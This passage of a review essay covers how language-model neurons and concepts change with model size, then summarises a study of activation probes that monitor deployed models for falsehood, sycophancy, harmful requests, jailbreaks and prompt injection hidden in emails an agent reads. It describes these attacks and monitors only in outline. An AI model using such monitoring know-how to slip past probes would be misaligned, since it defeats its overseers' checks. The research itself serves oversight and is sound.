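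Suppose a test set contains 200 all-capitals tokens, of which 80 are abbreviations, 70 are code constants and 50 are shouting. The small model's neuron fires on 190 of them and on 10 other tokens, so its precision and recall are both 0.95. A neuron in the larger model fires on all 80 abbreviations and nothing else, so its precision is 1.0 but its recall is only 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.57.

| Neurons that the probe uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
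|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: all capitals | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Larger model: abbreviations | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Larger model: abbreviations and constants | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Larger model: abbreviations, constants and shouting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The larger model can identify all-capitals text perfectly and can also distinguish the reasons tokens are in capitals, although its best single neuron scores much lower on this concept than the smaller model's. A single-neuron score can therefore fall even as a model's concepts become finer.

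But it could have other causes too, and Gurnee and colleagues offer the example as an explanation, not as a case they observed. Their capitalization labels record only whether a token is in capitals. None of their datasets labels abbreviations, code constants or shouting, so their probes couldn't have found the three proposed successors.

For each feature, the figures and appendix plot the score of the best neuron in each model, selected separately each time. They do not match a neuron in one model with its possible successors in another. Earlier researchers had reported apparent cases of neuron splitting, such as a neuron for hexadecimal numbers being replaced by neurons for particular characters like "3", but these reports came from informal inspection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, nevertheless lists the splitting of general concepts into finer ones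 as a finding of sparse probing.

Another, simpler explanation for the capitals is that a larger model might just make less use of neurons for them, without having acquired any finer concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found no sparse representation of prefixes and suffixes, and suggest that models don't need neurons for them because each token's initial list of numbers already contains the information. The same could be true of capitals, since whether a token is in capitals also depends only on the token.

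Gurnee and colleagues propose a better test but leave it to future work. They would train a probe to predict a general neuron's activation from the summed activations of several narrower neurons. Showing that a concept had split would require running the same text through both models and checking whether a few neurons in the larger model jointly reproduce the activations of the small model's neuron. It would also require labeling the subgroups and checking that the small model's other neurons don't already separate them.

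### Reading a mismatch from precision and recall

Precision and recall show the direction of a mismatch between a neuron and its label, which F1 does not. The abbreviation neuron has high precision and low recall because it is narrower than its label, while low precision and high recall suggest a neuron that is broader than its label or in superposition.

Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A neuron they found when looking for passive verbs had high recall but low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles used to describe nouns. Another, found when looking for verbs in general, had high precision but low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or several other forms.

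The scores correctly indicated that one neuron was broader than its label and the other narrower. But neither neuron matches a grammar-book category, so describing the second as just a piece of "verb" would be misleading. This looks more like reorganization than splitting, at least relative to the human labels. Determining whether it is also a reorganization relative to a smaller model would require comparing the two models' neurons directly.

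The scores also depend on which negative examples the test set includes. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for scientific paper titles. But titles accounted for less than half of the tokens that activated it, and most of the rest were section headings. Headings are so rare in random text that the test set contained too few to lower the score much. A test set with many headings would have shown that the neuron was broader than its label.

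### Several specific neurons or several shared ones

When a probe does badly with one neuron and well with three, the model may have three specific neurons that each respond to part of what the label covers, or the feature may be in superposition, with each neuron also responding to unrelated things.

Suppose another model has three shared neurons. Each fires on all 200 all-capitals tokens and on 300 unrelated tokens, a different 300 for each neuron. Each neuron has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 200/500 = 0.4, which again gives an F1 of 0.57. Only all-capitals tokens activate all three neurons, so a probe that uses all of them has an F1 of 1.0. The F1 scores at k = 1 and k = 3 are the same as for the three specific neurons, even though the shared neurons don't distinguish abbreviations from shouts.

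In the 1-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that responded to "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but their summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase they checked.

In the invented example, precision and recall would distinguish the two models. Real neurons can be harder to classify, because a neuron that fires on abbreviations and on some unrelated kind of text has low precision and low recall. If the unrelated text is rare, the test set may contain none of it, and the neuron will look perfectly specific.

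Another check is which neurons fire together. An abbreviation should activate only one of three neurons if they are specific, but all three if they are shared. Gurnee and colleagues used this reasoning for athletes, after finding neurons that seemed to specialize in particular sports. Only one fired for each athlete, which suggests a set of specific neurons rather than superposition.

But this check fails when a concept combines several properties. A living female soccer player could activate one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would fire together, as in superposition, even though each has a clear meaning.

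Most of the athlete neurons also turned out to respond to anything related to their sport, including words that don't name athletes. The researchers found this by averaging each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary. The supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A researcher who had tested only athletes' names could easily have reported that "athlete" had split into five kinds.

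### What removing a French neuron shows

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on nearly all text in one language. They recorded each neuron's activation on every token, so they could rule out that a "French" neuron responds only to French nouns. To see how much a model relies on such a neuron, they ablated it (fixed its activation at zero) and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

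Ablating one French neuron raised the loss (the prediction error) on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

The smaller effect in the larger model has at least three possible explanations. The model may have divided "French" into finer concepts, each handled by its own neuron, it may have several neurons that all detect French in general, or it may recognize French in some other way when one neuron is missing. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect of removing one is 40 times smaller. That may be a coincidence, but it is roughly what we would expect if each neuron contributed a smaller share to the same task.

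The effect of an ablation can also change a lot while the model's size and the neuron's concept stay the same. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a German neuron through the training of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. By the 13th saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, the neuron already distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.9, and by checkpoint 30 it reached 0.97. Yet ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. (They set the neuron to its average activation on English text instead of to zero.)

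The rest of the model changed, and later neurons that complete common German phrases came to depend on the German neuron being active. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training, though many did so only briefly. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. Even a very small model can therefore have accurate detectors that it barely uses. The size of an ablation effect measures how much a model relies on a neuron, but it is very little evidence of how fine the neuron's concept is.

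One could test the finer-concepts explanation by finding the larger model's other French neurons and checking which French tokens activate each. Neurons for finer concepts would each fail to fire on a large, describable part of French text, while redundant neurons would fire on the same tokens. Ablating these neurons together would show how much the model relies on the group.

### When categories appear across sizes and checkpoints

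In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used SAEs to study at what model size, and at what point in training, recognizable categories appear. They examined ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 25 training checkpoints of the largest.

They ran 26,074 multiple-choice questions from two academic tests through each model and kept the activations at the last token. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on the 12-billion-parameter model's activations, allowing only one latent to be active per question. A language model read ten questions that strongly activated each latent and wrote a label for it. The same model then judged whether the label applied to ten new questions, five that activated the latent and five that did not.

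Sawmya and colleagues kept labels with an F1 above 0.9. With ten questions, a label could pass with one false alarm but not with one miss. Because there were so few questions, a label that led to the right judgement only 80% of the time, independently for each question, would still pass about 24% of the time.

A latent counted towards any of nine subjects, such as physics or history, if the vector for its label had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the vector for the subject's name. This let in some very loose matches. The top three latents for history included "Comparative Analysis", and "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counted towards both biology and chemistry.

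Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the labelled concepts. Between 160 million and 410 million parameters, the share rose by 92.9 percentage points to about 95%, and it stayed high in all larger models. Most subjects followed this pattern, but business concepts appeared in the smallest models and became stable only above 1 billion parameters.

The jump may partly reflect the method rather than the models' concepts. The SAE belongs to the 12-billion-parameter model, so Sawmya and colleagues had to carry every smaller model's activations X into that model's space. They did this with the rotation W that minimizes

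‖XW − X₁₂B‖,

the distance between the smaller model's rotated activations and the largest model's activations on the same questions. This can only reveal concepts that the largest model's SAE contains. If a small model had one coarse concept where the largest had three, the method would have no latent with which to detect it.

The rotation might also work poorly for some of the smaller models. Sawmya and colleagues checked each rotation with two scores for how well it preserves the geometry of the activations, but a rotation can preserve that geometry without putting a model's concepts in the same directions as the largest model's. So the smaller models may lack the concepts, or they may represent them in an arrangement that a rotation can't align with the largest model's. Since only one latent can be active per question, a model whose rotated activations all landed in one region would keep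 activating the same few latents, however many concepts its original activations distinguished.

The checkpoints raise a similar doubt. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 training steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. But the share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganized its features, or that training had temporarily become less effective. If the model reorganized its features, it may have kept its concepts but moved them to directions that an SAE trained on the final checkpoint doesn't detect.

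Training a probe on each small model's own activations would avoid both problems. A probe could probably separate physics questions from history questions even in the 70-million-parameter model, because their vocabulary is so different. Finer distinctions, such as between two branches of physics, would better test whether the larger models had gained any concepts.

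## Neurons shared across models, and the competition for capacity

A probe can only find concepts that a researcher has thought to label. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) avoided labels by looking for neurons that respond to the same text in separately trained models. If two models from different organisations both have a neuron for dates, the neuron probably reflects something about language rather than an accident of one training run. They call these Rosetta neurons, after a 2023 study of vision models, *Rosetta Neurons*.

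### Matching neurons without labels

Dravid and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of text through two models and recorded every neuron's activations. Models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that begin and end at boundaries both models share. For a neuron u in one model and a neuron v in the other, they then computed the correlation

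sim(u, v) = (1/T) Σ_t (u_t − μ_u)(v_t − μ_v) / (σ_u σ_v),

where T is the number of stretches, μ is a neuron's average activation and σ is its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Two neurons count as shared only if they are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning each has its highest correlation with the other. For example, if a French neuron in model A correlates best with neuron 7 in model B, but neuron 7 correlates better with some other neuron in model A, the French neuron has no match.

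This rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match and still be only weakly correlated. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test, which required a neuron's best correlations with neurons in other training runs to exceed a random baseline by 0.5 on average. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 1.3% of neurons passed. Mutual matching paired 8.6% of neurons between two training runs of the same model, so many of those pairs are probably weakly correlated.

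### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues compared four families of language models: Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Each comparison used models of similar size, such as Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and OPT with 6.7 billion. The number of shared neurons R followed a power law in the number of neurons N,

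R = cN^a,

with an exponent a between 0.5 and 0.7. If the exponent is 0.6, ten times as many neurons gives 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as many shared neurons, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. For example, if a model with 100,000 neurons shares 5,000 of them (5%), a model with a million would share about 20,000 (2%).

The families differ in training data as well as design, so the researchers also matched two training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes. These are the counts at the end of training:

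| Parameters | Neurons | Shared neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The fitted exponent is 0.68. A larger model has more candidates for each match, which might produce some growth on its own, but two controls count against this explanation. Untrained models had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. When the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other model's text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

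I would still be careful about reading the count as a number of concepts.

After 1,000 training steps, the two 410-million-parameter runs shared 9,770 neurons, almost twice as many as at the end, although the models had learned much less at that point. By the stricter test, GPT-2 Small has about 1,530 universal neurons (4.2% of 36,864), while the larger GPT-2 Medium has 1,253 (1.3% of 98,304). The share falls with size, as Dravid and colleagues found, but the number falls too. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but part of the growth in shared neurons under mutual matching may come from looser matches.

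Setting 2,672 of the shared neurons to zero in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model damaged its predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) likewise reports that ablating such neurons significantly raises the loss.

Dravid and colleagues found similar exponents in image models of up to 5 billion parameters. The exception was DINOv3, a family of vision models from Meta, in which the number of shared neurons did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training pushes some internal representations to stay close to their earlier state, which may explain the difference. If so, the power law depends on a model's training as well as its size.

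### What the shared neurons respond to

Shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. To measure this, Dravid and colleagues compared the direction that each neuron adds to the model's activations with the output direction for every token in the vocabulary. They computed the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is near zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are far from the rest. A neuron that strongly promotes the names of months and little else would score high. The average score of shared neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero.

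This helps explain why earlier work disagreed about size and monosemanticity. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found more monosemantic neurons in larger toy models. But *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 neurons at random from each of several language models and found that monosemanticity fell with size. Both findings can be true if larger models have more selective neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. If 5.3% of neurons are shared, as in the table, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 53 of them.

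Kurtosis is only a proxy for monosemanticity, however, and it can rise for two reasons. A neuron may become cleaner, responding less to unrelated things, or narrower, responding to a more specific concept. The researchers also measured the kurtosis of the neurons' inputs, which can rise for the same reasons. A perfectly clean on-off signal that is on for 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95. If it is on for 0.1% of tokens, the figure is about 995, though the signal is no cleaner. Some of the rise in selectivity may therefore reflect rarer concepts rather than cleaner neurons.

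The shared neurons seem to respond to more specialized text in larger models. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most strongly activated each shared neuron in Pythia and counted how many came from each type of document. In larger models, code and mathematics were increasingly over-represented relative to their share of the text, while general prose and conversation declined. Qwen2.5 showed the same shift, but random samples of other neurons did not. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so the shift there was not due to larger models being trained on more code.

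One shared neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to JavaScript. The researchers chose it using ordinary Pile text, then tested it on a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the top ones until their total length reached that of the JavaScript in the collection. This selection matched the actual JavaScript with an F1 of 0.98. An unshared neuron from the same layer, chosen in the same way, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection.

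A single neuron can separate JavaScript from Python, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP, a fairly fine distinction within code. But this result comes from one neuron in one model, and the neuron was selected for its strong response to JavaScript. A smaller Pythia model might draw the same distinction using several neurons. Asking the 6.9-billion-parameter model to name each function's language also gave an F1 of 0.98, which suggests that the neuron is a convenient place to read the concept but not the only one.

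### Why the number grows more slowly than the model

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as a competition between features for clean neurons. Their model begins with a long list of features, ranked by how much each helps to reduce the loss. The importance of the feature at rank r falls as a power of its rank,

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1.

A feature's isolation score s_r is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else, measured in the neuron most dedicated to that feature. A score of 2 means the feature accounts for two thirds of that neuron's variance. A score of 0 means no single neuron isolates the feature, though the model may still represent it across many neurons.

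Isolating a feature has diminishing returns. Reading the feature from its neuron leaves 1/(1 + s_r) of the original uncertainty (measured as variance), where s_r is the feature's score. Raising the score from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, raising it to 3 halves it again, and raising it to 7 halves it a third time. Each halving is equally valuable but requires twice the increase in score of the previous one, so the benefit grows as log(1 + s_r).

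The total amount of isolation is limited. Networks keep the overall variance of their activations roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and every neuron has some noise, so the scores can add up to at most a constant κ times N. The best allocation therefore maximizes

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. Otherwise, moving some from one feature to another would improve the total. The value of a little more is w_r/(1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r has to be proportional to w_r. If r₀ is the rank at which the score reaches zero, this gives

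s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up the scores gives approximately r₀^β/(β − 1) when r₀ is large. Since this has to equal κN, r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

A feature produces a shared neuron if its score exceeds some threshold τ, because the same feature then dominates a neuron in both models. Solving s_r = τ shows that features exceed the threshold up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), which is a fixed fraction of r₀. The number of shared neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β).

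An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Suppose that in a small model r₀ is 100, and that the threshold is 2. With ten times as many neurons, r₀ rises to about 387:

| | Small model | Ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of feature 1 | 2,153 | about 20,500 |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 45 | 442 |
| Isolation of feature 50 | 2.2 | 29 |
| Isolation of feature 90 | 0.2 | 10 |
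| Isolation of feature 300 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Features above the threshold | 51 | 200 |

Feature 90 now has its own neuron, but most of the additional capacity goes to features that were already clean, so the number of shared neurons rises about fourfold rather than tenfold.

The theory accounts for several findings, including the rising selectivity and the shift to rarer kinds of text. But Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently, and a suitable value of β can reproduce any exponent between 0 and 1. When they simulated activations with the predicted isolation scores, their matching procedure recovered the expected exponents. This supports the link between isolation and matching, but it doesn't show that real models allocate capacity in this way.

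### The quantization hypothesis

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed that what a model learns consists of indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, which it acquires in order of how frequently they are useful. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and larger models have more of them.

Suppose the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and each quantum takes up C parameters. A model with P parameters then learns roughly P/C quanta. The share of predictions that need a missing quantum is proportional to (P/C)^(−α), so the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of model size. Many small jumps can thus add up to smooth overall improvement.

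Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks of varying frequency. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask had a size below which networks failed. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, where the loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most fell gradually over several sizes. That could mean most predictions draw on many quanta, or that learning is not discrete at all. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and also that scaling might entirely change what networks learn instead of adding to it.

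The two theories differ on what additional capacity does. Under the quantization hypothesis, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many quanta, because each one takes a fixed amount of capacity. In the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues, the amount per feature is not fixed, and much of the additional capacity goes to improving features the model already has. In both theories, models of every size share the same ranked list of items. A larger model gets further down the list, but no item splits into several as models grow.

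### Why small models lose rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that extra training is often not enough for a small model to learn the rarer items on such a list, even when the model would have room for a rare task if it were the only one.

Huang and colleagues study an artificial setting with 32 tasks, some much more frequent than others. Each task depends on its own features of the input, with strengths that decline from the first feature to the last. The model has to compress the input into N numbers that all the tasks share. They prove that the best such model keeps the N features with the highest *utility*, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

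Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the data and the other 5%, and the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each feature's strength by its task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's main feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth. A model with room for four features uses all of them on the common task, including one that is a sixteenth as strong as the main feature. A model with room for only one feature could learn the rare task's main feature if it were trained on that task alone.

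In the full experiment, five features captured 90% of the signal in any one task, so even a model with room for eight features could have handled any single task fairly well. Yet the error on tasks beyond a model's capacity stayed close to that of a constant guess, and extending training from 100,000 to a million steps did not help.

Huang and colleagues trace this to interference during training. If a rare task and a common task share one neuron, each example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task, and each example of the common task partly reverses the change. After G common examples with a learning rate of η, about e^(−2ηG) of the change remains. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 common examples, that is 14%. If the rare task appears only once per 1,000 common examples, the model has to learn it almost from scratch each time.

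A larger model avoids this because it can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they produce only weak updates. The size of those updates is at most

2√(λδ),

where λ is the utility of the strongest common feature and δ is the part of the common tasks' signal that the model has yet to capture. Cutting δ by a factor of 100 cuts this limit by a factor of 10. The rare task's features can then build up from one appearance to the next.

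To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small models learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while larger models kept enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt every model, but especially the small ones.

### Rare tasks in real language models

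Huang and colleagues then trained language models of the OLMo design, with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with an invented task mixed in. They gave each of 100 random words a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these words, followed by "pony" if the first had the lower number and "provisional" if it did not. They held out half of the word pairs for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the order of the words.

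The task's frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the task at lower frequencies and did better on the unseen pairs, so they were not just memorizing more examples. A second invented task, addition that wraps around at 100, gave a similar result.

The advantage of size depended on how rare the task was. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, performance on the task improved in step with general language ability, in much the same way for models of all sizes. At one example per batch of about 4 million tokens, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, while the larger ones continued to improve.

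The direct evidence of interference is somewhat weaker. In a 20-million-parameter model, the updates from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the task. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero. The small model's positive average would by itself help the task, but its similarity varied widely from batch to batch. This variation is the more relevant finding because it suggests that ordinary text was changing the task's neurons at random.

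These experiments show that a small model can lack a distinction because of its training data as much as its size. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model on more examples of a task may be cheaper than enlarging it. But their invented tasks are unusually self-contained. A natural concept such as sarcasm shares words and features with many other concepts, so a small model might learn it from fewer direct examples.

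### Missing features and faint ones

In Huang and colleagues' artificial setting, features outside the top N disappear completely. This is partly because the model is linear and so cannot benefit from superposition. Real language models may keep many more features, but represent them weakly.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue for a view in which small models can represent the same features as large ones, but more faintly. They distinguish weak superposition, in which a model represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them with some overlap. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. Increasing the width from 512 to 4,096 dimensions therefore reduces interference between features by a factor of eight, even if the model represents the same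 features. Liu and colleagues found that loss in four families of language models falls with width roughly as strong superposition predicts.

On this account, a larger model mainly represents the same features more clearly. The capacity model of Dravid and colleagues is compatible with this, since a feature with an isolation score of zero can still be spread over many neurons. A new shared neuron for JavaScript would then show only that the concept had become easier to detect, and smaller models might already have it. The OLMo results are better evidence of missing concepts, because the small models failed at the task itself and their activations contained less of the word-order information needed to solve it.

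### Added neurons and divided concepts

The evidence for added and more selective neurons in larger models is fairly good, but none of these studies traces one coarse concept in a small model into several finer ones in a larger model. Dravid and colleagues matched only models of similar size. They found more shared neurons in the larger pairs, but did not identify which neurons in the smaller models, if any, the additional ones had replaced.

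Their rule would not be enough for comparing models of different sizes, because it allows each neuron only one partner. In the earlier all-capitals example, abbreviations make up 40% of cases, code constants 35% and shouting 25%. If each neuron is either on or off and capitals are rare, the larger model's three neurons have correlations of about 0.63, 0.59 and 0.5 with the small model's single neuron. The rule would match that neuron to the abbreviation neuron, and the other two would look like additions.

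A larger model could also gain finer concepts without losing the coarse one. If "code" is near the top of the ranked list and "JavaScript" is much further down, a small model might have a neuron only for code, while a larger one might have a cleaner code neuron and a new one for JavaScript. This would differ from the neuron splitting proposed for Pythia, in which the general neuron becomes unnecessary.

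Measures of monosemanticity can't settle the matter either, because they depend on which concepts one counts as single. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron responding to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammals" and polysemantic if the concepts are individual species. To find out whether "code" had split, one could apply the combined-activation test suggested for Pythia's neurons, then check whether the larger model still has a general code neuron.

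## Safety probes on twenty models of different sizes

A search for dedicated neurons misses concepts that a model spreads over many neurons, so it can make a small model's concepts look coarser than they are. A probe that uses all of a layer's activations avoids this problem, though someone still has to choose the labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained such probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Developers use these probes to monitor deployed models because a probe reuses activations the model already computes and adds very little computation.

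All 20 were base models, which have learned only to predict text. They came from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. Qwen2.5 has the widest range, with seven sizes.

### Six datasets of near-identical pairs

Many public safety datasets are too easy for a study like this. On 14 of them, Wu and Wei found that a classifier based only on which words and short phrases a text contained could separate the labels fairly well or even perfectly. They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, each made of two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label.

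| Dataset | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|
| Truth | Whether a named person served in the US Army (true) or the Marine Corps (false) |
| Sycophancy | Whether the claim that the assistant agrees with is true or false |
| Policy violation | Which policy clause accompanies the same piece of content |
| General harm | Whether someone wants to print passable banknotes or stage money |
| Jailbreak | The same kind of request, inside text that pushes a model to comply |
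| Prompt injection | The same kind of request, inside data such as an email that an AI agent reads |

For each model and dataset, they trained two kinds of probe on between 32 and a million labelled examples and tested them on 36,000 others. The last-token probe reads one layer at the end of the prompt, while the streaming probe reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the streaming probe has 100,352.

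### Two laws for probe error

Wu and Wei measured each probe by its error, E = 1 − AUROC. On the truth dataset, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. An error of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an error of 0.05 means the probe ranks one in twenty such pairs incorrectly.

With a million labels, the streaming probe's error on truth fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The seven sizes lie close to a power law,

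E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.86. Wu and Wei treat E(N) as a floor that the error approaches as the number of labels D grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400.

With no labels, the error is 0.5. The final fraction is the share of the gap between 0.5 and the floor that remains. Labels and size enter that fraction only as D√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap.

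With 1,000 labels, a 7-billion-parameter model has a floor of 0.098 and a remaining share of 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 2.65) = 56%, so its predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56 ≈ 0.32. A 72-billion-parameter model has a floor of 0.059 and a remaining share of 29%, so its predicted error is about 0.18.

| Truth, 1,000 labels | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the law | 0.32 | 0.18 |
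| Using a separate label constant for each model | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Measured | above 0.20 | between 0.10 and 0.15 |

The measured ranges come from the number of labels each model needed to reach certain errors. The 72-billion-parameter model had already reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels, so probes do better on it than the law predicts. They probably do worse than predicted on the 7-billion-parameter model, which needed 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20, twice as many as the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models are clearly easier to read overall, but a model isn't always easier to read than the next smaller one.

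### Differences between families

The same two laws fit the other four families, but with quite different constants:

| Family | Sizes tested | Error after doubling the size | Labels to get halfway to the floor, at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | × 0.76 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | × 0.79 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | × 0.86 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | × 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | × 0.93 | 510 |

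The rows for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are less reliable. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, the exponent ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and the fit for one pair implied that larger models are harder to read.

Still, the fitted lines for the two Qwen generations differ widely. A Qwen3.5 model with 8 billion parameters would have a floor of about 0.057, which the Qwen2.5 line reaches only at around 78 billion. Training also matters within a single model. The last-token probe's error on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released version. Someone comparing a small model with a large one from a different family could therefore easily mistake the effect of better training for the effect of size.

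Within a model family, the laws extrapolate reasonably well. Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three of the smallest models and predicted the next size up. With the most labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Neighbouring sizes don't differ much, though, so repeating the last model's error also does fairly well. The laws came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, and repetition did so in 49%. The laws' advantage is clearer over larger jumps in size. Laws fitted to Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters predicted the errors at 32 and 72 billion to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for repetition. Predictions were considerably worse with fewer labels.

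### Reading one distinction more clearly

The labels are the same at every model size, so a falling error means that a given distinction becomes easier for a probe to read as models grow. These results don't show that larger models have finer concepts.

Suppose the probe's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width. An error of 0.18 then means that the curves' centres are 1.3 standard deviations apart, and an error of 0.056 means that they are 2.2 apart. This wider separation accounts for the whole improvement from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, without the larger model having to divide "false" into kinds of falsehood.

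The truth dataset also conflates having a concept of truth with having factual knowledge. A small model might represent truth well but lack facts such as which branch of the military someone served in. The sycophancy dataset partly controls for this by keeping only facts that a small Qwen2.5 model judged correctly. On the fitted line, error on the sycophancy dataset falls about eightfold between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, compared with threefold on the truth dataset, which suggests that larger models gain more than knowledge. But the filter looks weak. About 12% of the truth pairs passed it, and random guessing would have passed 25%, so many of the facts it kept may be lucky guesses.

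The harm dataset comes closer to testing granularity. A model whose only relevant concept was "printing money" would treat the banknote request and the stage-money request the same way, so telling them apart requires a fairly fine distinction. The streaming probe needed about 560,000 labels in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 120 in the largest to reach an error of 0.10 on this dataset.

The small model may represent the same boundary faintly, as the superposition account of scaling would suggest, or it may not represent the boundary at all. In the second case, a probe trained on half a million examples could still learn which combinations of words are harmless and build the distinction from simpler features. The fewer labels a probe needs, the more confident we can be that the model itself represents the distinction.

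The choice of probe also affects the error. With a million truth labels, switching from the last-token probe to the streaming probe cut the error on the smallest Qwen2.5 model by 0.08, roughly the gain from a model four times as large, according to the last-token probe's scaling line. With few labels, the simpler last-token probe does better at every model size. Using different probes on a small and a large model could therefore create an apparent difference between them or hide a real one.

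### Other probes across model sizes

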